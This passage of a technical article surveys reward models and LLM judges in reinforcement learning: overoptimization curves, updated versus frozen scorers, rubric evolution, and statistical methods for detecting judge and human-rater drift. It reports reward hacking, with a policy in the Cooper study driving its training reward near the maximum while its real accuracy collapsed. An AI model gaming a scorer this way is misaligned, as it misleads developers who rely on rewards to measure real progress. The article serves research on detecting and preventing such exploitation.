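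Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The stand-in's score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it roughly followed the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

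where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, $R$ peaks when $d$ is about 2.7 and is back to zero at about 7.4. Larger reward models reached higher peaks.

### A fixed reward model that failed

In a more recent example, *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to solve maths problems. The scorer was a reward model that read the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, then estimated the probability that the response was right. On a benchmark, it classified 89.4% of responses correctly, more than a competing model six times its size.

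It still failed as a fixed reward. Around step 120, the policy's accuracy on a maths test fell from 58% to below 52%, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1, the maximum. In the final results, accuracy was 29.7%, compared with 54.6% before training. A policy from a different model family also ended up worse than it started.

Hong and colleagues then updated the reward model at every training step. A simple program that checks final answers picked a correct response from the policy's latest attempts. A language model rewrote that response to reach a wrong answer, and the program confirmed that the new answer was wrong. The reward model then learned to score the original above the rewrite. The program recognises only 63% of correct responses, because it can't read unusual formats, but 96% of the responses it accepts are correct, which makes it a good source of training examples.

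With these updates, the policy's accuracy rose to 58.1% and did not collapse. The reward model's own accuracy on the benchmark stayed at about 89.7%. Two reward models with almost the same benchmark accuracy had therefore produced very different policies, probably because a fixed benchmark contains few of the odd responses that a policy discovers when it trains against a scorer.

The checking program was also a fixed scorer, and policies trained directly on its verdicts averaged 57.5% across five benchmarks, compared with 58.0% for those trained with the updated reward model. So a fixed scorer can remain useful if the policy can't easily exploit its errors. However, most open-ended tasks have no such program.

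### Updating a reward model on open-ended tasks

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, found a way to update the scorer without human labels or a checking program. They call the scorer a "Judge", but it is a trained reward model, not a prompted language model. Two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, play the other roles. The "Challenger" writes tasks and the "Solver", which is the policy, answers them. Each iteration has three stages:

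1. The Challenger trains for 5 steps to write tasks on which the Solver scores badly, with penalties for repetitive or malformed tasks.
2. The Solver trains for 15 steps to raise its scores, using the tasks on which the scores of its answers vary most.
3. The reward model trains for 8 steps on pairs of answers, learning to score the better one higher.

Which answer in a pair counts as better depends on how the answers were produced, not on the reward model's own scores. In some pairs, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's because only the Solver has trained to answer. In the rest, the Challenger splits a task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the Solver's answer to the whole task in one go.

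Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. The Solver's answer beat the Challenger's in 87.9% of pairs at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. The combined answer won 21.1% of its comparisons in the first iteration and fewer than half in each of the first three. It later won 70% to 80%. By Claude's verdicts, most of the labels on pairs with a combined answer were wrong early in training.

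Updating the reward model still helped in the end. With updating, the Solver's average score rose over ten iterations from 44.9 to 54.4 on benchmarks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. With the reward model frozen, the scores reached 52.7 and 16.4, so the Solver made about four-fifths of the gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths on open-ended tasks.

The two versions performed about equally well for the first three iterations. Chu and colleagues think the frozen reward model then reached the limit of its ability to tell the Solver's good answers from its bad ones. But most of the combined answers also began to beat the single attempts in the fourth iteration, so the updates may have started to help only once their labels were mostly right. The frozen version levelled off, whereas Hong and colleagues' policy collapsed, but Chu and colleagues plotted each version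 only up to its best checkpoint, which would hide any later decline.

### Updating a prompted judge's rubric

Developers can also change a judge's criteria while keeping its weights fixed. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* describes one such method, RACE, in which the judge is a prompted Qwen3-1.7B whose weights never change. A single larger model, Qwen3-8B, is both the policy and the rubric writer.

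For each prompt, the larger model writes a rubric and eight answers, and the judge scores the answers against the rubric. If the scores vary, the policy trains on them. If the scores are nearly equal and the answers are alike, RACE skips the group. If the scores are nearly equal but the answers differ, RACE treats the rubric as faulty and saves the prompt with its highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

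When too many groups have high, nearly equal scores for a sustained period, the policy stops training and the rubric writer starts. It writes eight new rubrics for each saved prompt, and the judge scores the two saved answers under each one. A rubric's reward is the new gap between the two scores divided by the old gap, clipped to between −1 and 1. If the old gap was 0.10, a rubric that produces a gap of 0.08 gets a reward of 0.8, and one that puts the other answer ahead by 0.05 gets −0.5. Policy training resumes once the rubrics stop improving.

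After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks. Policies trained on fixed rubrics averaged 70.1% with rubrics from Qwen3-8B and 71.0% with rubrics from GPT-4.1. A method that switched between policy and rubric training every 50 steps reached 71.3%. All four used the same judge.

RACE can restore missing differences between scores, but it doesn't check whether they are right. The order of each saved pair comes from the judge's own earlier scores, so if the judge scored the worse answer higher, the rubric writer learns to favour that answer too. If all eight answers tied exactly, a tie-breaking rule sets the order, and the rubric writer may learn an arbitrary preference. Hong et al. and Chu et al. avoided this problem by taking their labels from outside the scorer.

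*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also used a prompted judge, Qwen3.5-27B, but an AI "designer" could change how the judge scored each criterion and how the scores were combined, as well as the criteria themselves. For instance, if a policy began to invent statistics, a separate penalty would lower its overall score more than a new criterion about evidence, which might barely lower it.

Every five training steps, the designer examined recent answers and their scores, diagnosed a fault and proposed several repairs. The current scoring system and each proposed version then scored the same saved answers. A repair took effect only if it corrected the fault without disrupting scores that were already sound.

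The table shows the quality of the resulting policies on writing and role-play, averaged over three AI judges not used in training.

| Scoring system during training | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric for every prompt | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| A fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| EvoRS, updated throughout | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| Final EvoRS system, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

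The last row is the most informative because it shows what happened when the final scoring system was used from the start. If updating helped only by producing a better scoring system, this should have worked at least as well. But on role-play, the policy trained this way scored slightly below the starting policy. The changes during training evidently mattered, probably because each one addressed faults the policy had at the time.

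Updating the judge can also fail. Two other methods that adjusted their criteria during training lowered the policy's role-play score to 59.6 and 58.6. When Li and colleagues let EvoRS change only its criteria, it scored 61.2, so most of its advantage on role-play came from also being able to change the scoring.

### When a critic's advice goes stale

A critic gives the policy advice instead of a score. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), the policy attempts a task, a critic writes eight pieces of advice, and the policy tries again with each one. A separate scorer marks every attempt. If the score goes from $s_0$ to $s_1$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's reward is

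$$g = \ln\left(\frac{1.1 - s_0}{1.1 - s_1}\right)$$

An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.05. This encourages the critic to find the small faults that remain late in training.

The table shows the final scores of a Qwen3-4B policy on four kinds of task.

| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
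| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Answering questions by searching | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

On the shopping task, the policy with the frozen critic did well early on, but its progress slowed and the policy with the updated critic overtook it. On household tasks and science experiments, using the frozen critic was worse than using no critic. With a larger policy, it was still worse on science experiments but not on household tasks.

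The researchers think the frozen critic's advice became outdated as the policy's mistakes changed. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose failed attempts from early, middle and late training, and the most common causes of failure shifted. However, they seem to have frozen the critic before training it to give advice, so the comparison mixes the benefit of training a critic with the benefit of keeping it up to date. The critic in this set-up also can't reward a bad answer, so these results are weaker evidence against frozen judges than the results on reward models and rubrics.

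### Reasons to keep the scorer fixed

A fixed scorer makes it easier to find out why a policy improved. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained chemistry models on tasks that can run in both directions, such as describing a molecule in words and working out a molecule from its description. When the policy described a molecule, a frozen copy of the same model acted as the judge, and the reward was the log-probability that the copy assigned to the original molecule given the description. Kong and colleagues froze the copy to keep the reward "strictly stationary" and isolate the effect of training for round-trip consistency. If the copy had also been learning, the reward could have risen either because the descriptions became clearer or because the copy got better at reading them.

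The same reasoning applies to comparisons between training runs. Suppose a developer tries two learning rates. If one frozen judge scores both runs, the rewards are on the same scale. If each run instead updates its own judge on its own policy's answers, the judges will diverge, and a higher reward in one run may only reflect a more lenient judge.

Kong and colleagues also tried a compromise. They kept the judge fixed for a round of training, then replaced it with the improved model and trained the opposite task. Over four rounds, the model kept improving at predicting reaction products and at working backwards from products to ingredients. Because the judge changes between rounds, only rewards from the same round share a standard.

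Another possibility is to improve a judge before freezing it. In *JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026), the judge was a program built around a prompted language model. The researchers had an AI model revise the program using online clothes-shopping attempts with known true scores. They then froze the judge and used it to guide 40 rounds of changes to the software of an agent that shopped for other products. Starting from a basic agent, this produced an average score of 0.79 out of 1 on new tasks, compared with 0.70 under an ordinary frozen judge with a fixed rubric. This was probably a much milder test than reinforcement learning, because the search tried only 40 versions of the agent's software and changed no model weights.

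The improved judge was worse at recognising complete failures. On attempts that deserved a score of zero, its scores were too high by 0.30 to 0.40 on average, compared with 0.15 for the fixed-rubric judge. The exact figures are uncertain because the two sets of 500 attempts that Teng and colleagues examined contained only 15 and 22 such failures. But the revisions aimed to reduce the average error, which can fall even when errors on rare failures grow. Every update to a judge carries this risk, so developers should test each new version on a saved set of serious failures as well as on ordinary answers.

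### How updating changes the meaning of a score

When the judge changes, so does the meaning of its scores. Let $J_1$ and $J_6$ be the versions of the judge in months one and six, and let $J(\pi)$ be the average score that a version gives to the answers of policy $\pi$. The change in the reported score is then

$$J_6(\pi_6) - J_1(\pi_1) = \big[J_6(\pi_6) - J_6(\pi_1)\big] + \big[J_6(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_1)\big]$$

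Rescoring old answers with the latest judge separates the policy's improvement from the judge's drift. Suppose the average score is 7.0 in January and 7.2 in June, but June's judge gives January's answers only 6.1. By June's standard, the policy has improved by 1.1 points, while the judge has become 0.9 points stricter on the January answers. A developer who hadn't saved those answers would see only a 0.2-point gain.

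The usual way of updating a reward model does not stop its severity from drifting. Hong et al. and Chu et al. both train on pairs of answers, with a loss that depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the reward model can become harsher or more lenient overall without changing the loss. This does little harm to policy training, which depends mostly on how answers to the same prompt compare, but it makes the average reward a poor measure of progress.

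Hong and colleagues' results show that the reward can be misleading. The average reward stayed around 0.5 with the updated reward model while the policy became more accurate, but approached 1 with the fixed one while the policy's accuracy collapsed. A developer who chose between the two policies by their reward would have kept the less accurate one.

An updated judge can therefore hide progress, just as Chatbot Arena's increasingly harsh voters did.

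### Using a separate frozen judge to measure progress

Developers can update the judge that supplies the rewards and keep another judge frozen to measure progress. The policy never trains on the frozen judge's scores, so it has no direct way to learn that judge's weaknesses. In the earlier example, a frozen judge that didn't overrate length would give lower scores as answers grew past 300 words, even as the training score rose from 10 to 11. If the two scores diverge like this, developers should pause training and have people compare the answers.

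The arrangement also makes a stronger model affordable for measurement. In RACE, the training judge scored 512 answers per policy update, or 256,000 over 500 updates. A progress judge that scored 500 answers at each of ten checkpoints would score 5,000, about 2% as many.

But the two judges need to make different mistakes. Suppose the progress judge also overrates length, but by only half a point per hundred words. It would score the original 100-word answers 6.5 and the 500-word ones 8.5, a gain of two points with no change in quality. Choosing a progress judge from another model family should reduce the overlap, though judges from different families still share some errors.

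Developers can also overoptimise against the progress judge without training on it. Suppose they test 20 equally good checkpoints, and random error in each average score has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If they keep the highest-scoring checkpoint, its score will be about 0.19 points too high on average. Choosing the rubric, data and training settings by the same score would increase this overestimate and could also favour whatever the progress judge overrates. Developers should therefore reserve some prompts for measurement and not use the results to make these choices.

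No published experiment seems to compare this arrangement with using a single frozen or a single updated judge. The closest example is *EvoRS*, in which three judges assessed the policies but supplied no rewards. Li and colleagues also checked the role-play answers for signs of exploitation, using categories that the designer never saw. They found such signs in 6.1% of the starting policy's answers, 7.4% after training with one fixed rubric, and 5.3% after training with EvoRS. These measurements come from a single study and can't show how well a progress judge would work over many months.

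Even so, separate judges are probably the best choice for a long programme, as long as the updates are based on something more reliable than the training judge's own ratings. For a short run, one frozen judge may be enough, since Chu and colleagues' updates helped little in the first three iterations. In both cases, developers need fresh human labels to check that the frozen judge remains accurate.

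## How can human raters and a fixed judge check each other?

Developers can use human labels to check whether a judge has changed, and a frozen judge's scores to check whether human raters have. Each check assumes that the side used as the reference has stayed the same, so developers need a way to test that assumption.

### Stored human labels as anchors

When a hosted judge's scores fall, either the judge or the model it scores may have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a set of anchor items. People label the anchors once, before monitoring begins, and the current judge rescores them at regular intervals. Changes in the model can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the stored labels changes, the judge must have changed.

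It is hard to tell when the gap has moved by more than chance. A common practice is to run a standard significance test (a z-test) on the latest gaps every time a new one arrives, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. The overall risk grows with each test, reaching 75% after 27 independent tests. In Li's experiments, this rolling test gave false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

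Li's alternative works like a running bet that the judge has changed. Let $g_i$ be the gap on the $i$-th rescored anchor, rescaled so that 0.5 means the judge matches the human label, and let $g_0$ be the average gap at the start. A bet that the judge has become harsher starts with a stake of 1, and each anchor multiplies it by

$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i (g_0 - g_i)$$

The size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, depends only on earlier anchors. A second bet, with the sign reversed, tests for a judge that has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that a stake will *ever* reach 100 is at most 1%. Developers can therefore look at the result after every anchor without increasing the risk of a false alarm. With five scoring criteria there are ten bets, so a threshold of 100 keeps the total risk to at most 10%.

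Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, $g_0$ is 0.5, and the judge suddenly scores every anchor 0.25 lower. The rescaled gap falls by half that amount, to 0.375. With $\lambda = 2$, the largest bet allowed here, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.25, and the stake passes 100 after 21 anchors. If the judge rescores one anchor for every five new outputs, those 21 anchors take 105 outputs. Li simulated a shift of this size with added noise, and the median delay on one dataset was 120.

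### Blaming the judge or the system

Another running test checks the judge's scores on new outputs for a fall in quality. A harsher judge can also set off this alarm, so Li's rule allows a set number of further outputs for the anchor alarm to follow. If the anchor alarm comes before the quality alarm or within that window, the rule attributes the quality alarm to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the alarm to the system that produced the outputs.

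Li tested the rule on streams of 1,200 outputs, with 200 anchors and a change at output 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which raised the average score on most criteria by 0.02 to 0.07. The anchor alarm sounded in all 60 runs on chat answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Two of the 60 chat alarms probably came before the change, because Li's comparison with other methods gives a detection rate of 97%. The median delay was about 500 outputs. When the judge rescored only one anchor for every 20 outputs, from a set of 50, the alarm sounded in 4 of 60 runs.

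The rule never attributed this change to the system, but it could hardly have done so, because the new judge was more lenient and the quality test detects only falls. Li therefore ran a harder test by giving the same judge a stricter prompt. With a wait of up to 300 outputs for the anchors, the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chat answers and in all 120 on summaries. With a wait of only 50 outputs, it was correct in 91 of the 120 chat runs.

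In half of these runs the system had also got worse, but the rule still attributes the problem only to the judge. Li reasons that nobody can trust a quality alarm from a judge that has changed. Developers would have to check the system again after measuring the new judge's gap.

Li designed the method for finished products, where the worry is that they get worse. A policy in training should improve, so a judge that grows more lenient is at least as dangerous, because it can make the policy seem to improve when it hasn't. The anchors cover this case because the method bets on changes in both directions. They are less sensitive to a change that affects only one topic, such as code, because Li pools the topics.

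The method also assumes that the human labels remain valid. If the developers change their standard in March, a frozen judge will still match January's labels as well as before, so the method won't detect that both are out of date. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time, but the new labels will include any drift in the raters, so developers need to check the raters too.

### Using the judge to check the raters

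The figures in this example are invented. A policy trains for five rounds, and after each round people and a frozen judge score a sample of its new outputs from 0 to 10. In round 5, people also re-rate the outputs from round 1.

| Outputs | Human average | Judge average | Human minus judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, rated in round 1 | 6.0 | 6.2 | −0.2 |
| Round 5, rated in round 5 | 6.4 | 7.6 | −1.2 |
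| Round 1, re-rated in round 5 | 5.4 | 6.2 | −0.8 |

Between rounds 1 and 5, human scores on new outputs fell by one point relative to the judge's. People may have become one point stricter while the policy improved by 1.4 points, as the judge's scores suggest. Or people's standards may have stayed the same while the policy improved by only 0.4 points, and the judge overrates the new outputs by one point more than the old ones. The first two rows fit both explanations equally well.

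Let $H_1$ and $H_5$ be the average scores that people would give by their standards in rounds 1 and 5, and let $J$ be the judge's average. For policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_5$, the change in the gap is

$$\big[H_5(\pi_5) - H_1(\pi_5)\big] + \Big(\big[H_1(\pi_5) - J(\pi_5)\big] - \big[H_1(\pi_1) - J(\pi_1)\big]\Big)$$

The first bracket is human drift, and the rest is the change in the judge's error, measured by the round 1 standard. Both depend on $H_1(\pi_5)$, the score people would have given the new outputs in round 1. Nobody can observe this score because those outputs did not exist then. The gap therefore gives the sum of the two parts but not the size of each.

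When people re-rated the old outputs, they scored them 0.6 points lower, so they had become stricter. If this lowered their scores for the new outputs by the same amount, human drift accounts for 0.6 of the one-point change, and the change in the judge's error accounts for the other 0.4. By the round 1 standard, the new outputs would then score 7.0, so the policy improved by 1.0 points. The raw human scores rose by 0.4, and the judge's scores rose by 1.4.

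This depends on the shift being the same for weak and strong answers. If people had become 0.6 points stricter about weak answers but a full point stricter about strong ones, human drift would explain the whole gap and the judge's error would not have changed. Developers can check for this by having people re-rate old outputs of varying quality. In every round, they can also have people re-rate the previous round's outputs, which are closer in quality to the current ones, and add up the shifts. The random error grows with each shift added, so if four shifts each have a standard error of 0.1, their total has a standard error of 0.2.

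Re-rating also takes a lot of labels. If the raters were as inconsistent as those in the Duke study, developers would need about 480 independent re-ratings to measure the average shift to within 0.2 points. They should scatter the old outputs, unmarked, through ordinary batches, because Cooper and Yamagishi's listening tests suggest that scores depend on what else people are rating.

The judge can score every output cheaply, so a change in the gap between its scores and the human ratings gives an early warning that re-rating is worth doing. A steady gap is weaker evidence that nothing has changed. If people became half a point stricter while the judge began to underrate the new outputs by half a point, the gap would stay the same. Developers should therefore do some re-rating on a fixed schedule.

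A judge is more reliable for finding one rater who has drifted from the others. If developers assign outputs to raters at random, any change in the judge's error shifts the gap between each rater's scores and the judge's by about the same amount. A rater whose gap moves by a point while everyone else's stays the same has probably drifted. Developers can't use this comparison to detect drift that all the raters share.

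### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

Developers can also use human labels to correct a judge's average score on current outputs, through a method called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores a large set of outputs, and people label a small random sample of them. Developers then subtract the judge's average error on the sample from its average score on the full set, as in Sunkavalli's simplest calibration. For example, if the judge accepts 83% of 10,000 answers, and people accept 7 percentage points more of a 200-answer sample than the judge does, the corrected estimate is 90%. Because the labels are new, developers don't have to assume that the judge makes the same errors as it did last month.

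To see how much human labelling this saves, let $\bar H$ and $\bar J$ be the average human and judge scores on the $n$ labelled outputs, and let $\mu_J$ be the judge's average on the large set. The estimate is

$$\hat q = \bar H - w(\bar J - \mu_J)$$

If the judge scores the sample higher than the large set, the sample is probably better than average, so the human average should come down. The weight $w$ determines how much it comes down. Setting $w$ to 1 subtracts the judge's whole estimated error, as in the example, and setting it to 0 leaves the human average unchanged.

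If judge labels are so plentiful that $\mu_J$ has almost no random error, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_H^2 - 2w\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_J + w^2\sigma_J^2\right)$$

where $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_J$ are the standard deviations of the human and judge scores, and $\rho$ is their correlation. This is smallest when $w = \rho\,\sigma_H/\sigma_J$, and the variance is then $\sigma_H^2(1-\rho^2)/n$. Human labels alone would have a variance of $\sigma_H^2/n$. The judge therefore makes each human label worth

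$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. This factor is 1.3 when the correlation is 0.5, and 5.3 when it is 0.9. The choice of weight matters too. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out and their correlation is below 0.5, a weight of 1 gives a worse estimate than ignoring the judge.

Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail scores and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method can do better than this. They also prove that the factor is at most two when the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

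The limit makes sense because a strong model rarely fails. If it fails on 10% of outputs and the judge is wrong on at least as many, much of what the judge rejects may be good, or the judge may miss many of the real failures. Either way, people still have to do most of the work of measuring the failure rate.

A judge may reduce the number of human labels needed by less as training goes on, even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of good outputs and 80% of bad ones. When half of the policy's outputs are good, 200 human labels combined with the judge's labels are as informative as about 396 human labels alone. When 90% of outputs are good, that figure falls to about 291. If the remaining bad outputs are also subtler and the judge catches only half of them, it falls to about 227.

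In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, pass-or-fail verdicts from a judge reduced the number of expert labels needed by a factor of more than two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped, but the factor stayed below two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. A more accurate judge could raise the limit on this factor, to four if it makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model. The same mathematics applies to people, so crowdworkers who are less accurate than the evaluated model can't replace more than half of the expert labels.

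Prediction-powered inference also treats the current human labels as correct. In the five-round example, it would lower the judge's 7.6 to the raters' 6.4, which removes the judge's error but adds all the human drift. Developers who want to measure progress by the round 1 standard would then have to add back the 0.6 points they found by re-rating.

The method corrects an average, whereas training often needs better scores for individual answers. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use a small set of human labels for this. In simplified form, their model is

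$$z_J = a z_H + c x$$

Here $z_H$ is an underlying human preference score, $z_J$ is the judge's version of that score, and $x$ is a feature that may sway the judge, such as length. Suppose $a = 0.8$, $c = 0.5$ and $x$ is the number of extra words in hundreds. A judge's score of 2.0 then corresponds to a human score of 2.5 for an answer of ordinary length and about 1.9 for one that is 100 words longer. The method brought six judges into closer agreement with people on two benchmarks. Like prediction-powered inference, the method can only match the judge to the standard people held when they gave the labels.

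### Modelling each rater's severity

Adding 0.6 points to every human score treats the raters as a group, but some may have drifted much more than others. Models from exam marking estimate each rater's severity separately. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply the best known of these, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of AI outputs:

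$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \beta_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side compares the chance that rater $j$ gives a score of $k$ with the chance that they give the score just below it. On the right, $\theta$ is the output's quality, $\delta$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and $\beta_j$ is the rater's severity. $\tau_{jk}$ is how hard it is to move up to score $k$ with this rater, and it accounts for people who avoid the ends of the scale.

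Suppose the terms other than severity add up to 1. A lenient rater with $\beta_j = -0.5$ would then choose the higher of the two neighbouring scores 82% of the time, and a harsh rater with $\beta_j = 0.5$ would choose it 62% of the time. Fitting the model to many such ratings gives estimates of each rater's severity and each output's quality.

Rater harshness can be separated from output quality only if the raters' work overlaps. If one team rated all of January's outputs and another rated all of June's, low scores in June could mean harsher raters or worse outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five ratings per output, with enough shared outputs to connect all the raters.

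Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the statistical model on 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected from 15 people, who scored news summaries from 19 sources on a seven-point scale. By raw average, the best AI summaries came from T5, a model trained without human feedback. After the ratings were adjusted for rater harshness, two models trained with human feedback ranked above T5 and even above the summaries written by people. Harsh raters had scored one of those two models. The new ranking is less certain because the researchers fitted the statistical model separately to each source after a joint version did not work. They call the result a proof of concept.

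The standard model also assumes that each rater's severity stays constant, which is exactly what drift violates. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* allows it to change from one period to the next:

$$\beta_{jt} \sim N(\beta_{j,t-1}, \sigma_j)$$

Rater $j$'s severity in period $t$ is likely to be close to their severity in the period before, and $\sigma_j$ measures how much it tends to change from one period to the next. The estimate for June can therefore use the ratings from May, which helps when a rater has rated few items in June.

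Raters can change in ways other than severity. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, let a score depend on the quality of the item the rater saw just before, and let the rater's resolution rise or fall over a long session. These additions could capture contrast effects and fatigue, but the researchers applied their model to smell tests and clinical assessments, not AI outputs.

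Unless something connects the periods, such as re-rated outputs, these models cannot detect drift that all the raters share. A frozen judge could provide another connection if developers added it to the model as a rater whose severity never changes. But any change in the judge's error would then appear as human drift, as in the five-round example. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting separate models to human and AI raters, but the judge then cannot connect one month's human ratings to another's.

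Exam researchers have used an automated scorer to put two sets of human ratings on the same scale. In *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, Uto and Aramaki (2024) had two groups of essays with no writers or raters in common. They trained a scorer on the first group, using quality estimates adjusted for rater severity, and had it predict the quality of the second group's essays on the first group's scale. They then used those predictions to convert the second group's human results to that scale. This worked about as well as the usual method does with a few shared writers. However, both groups wrote on the same task, and a policy's answers in January and June could differ much more than these essays did.

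### When raters disagree about the standard

A severity model can mislead developers when raters disagree about what the rubric means. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that the Rasch tradition requires the data to fit the model. A rater who is harsh on one kind of answer and average on the rest does not fit a model with a single severity term per rater.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* gives an example from a mock Thai bar exam in 2026. Three trained examiners and 26 AI judges gave the same 15 answers marks out of 10, using the same official grading rules and model answers. Three of the answers had the right conclusion but didn't cite the decisive section of the law. The rules don't specify how serious that omission is. Two examiners treated it as minor and gave these answers between 6 and 8, while the third gave them 1, 1 and 2.

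The AI judges mostly agreed with the majority. On the three contested answers, 22 of the 26 judges gave an average score of 5 or more, and another three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.3, though it gave one of the answers 5.5. The 22 judges came from many companies and included large and small models.

The researchers point out that developers who choose a judge by its agreement with a human panel will tend to reject any judge that takes the minority view. This gives good reason to expect the same bias in other projects, but it doesn't explain this result, because the researchers didn't select the 26 judges for agreement. Some judges may also have been compromising between the examiners, since four of the 22 judges averaged between 5 and 6 on the contested answers, where the three examiners averaged 5.1. The study covers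 only three contested answers to one question, so the same split might not appear elsewhere.

It does show that agreement can be misleading. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.77 among the three AI judges studied most closely and 0.36 among the examiners. With the contested answers excluded, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73. Nearly all of the AI judges' apparent advantage came from their reading an ambiguous rule the same way.

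A simple severity correction would work badly for the strict examiner, whose average over all 15 answers was about 1.65 points below that of the other two. Adding 1.65 to every score would raise the examiner's average on the contested answers only to 3.0, against 6.9 for the other two. On the remaining answers, where the examiner was already nearly in line with the others, the average would rise to 7.2, against 6.2, making the examiner look lenient.

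If most of a programme's raters moved from the lenient reading to the strict one between January and June, a frozen judge would probably keep applying the lenient one. Comparing its scores with theirs would show that the raters had changed, but not which reading was right. Developers would have to decide that and write the answer into the rubric.
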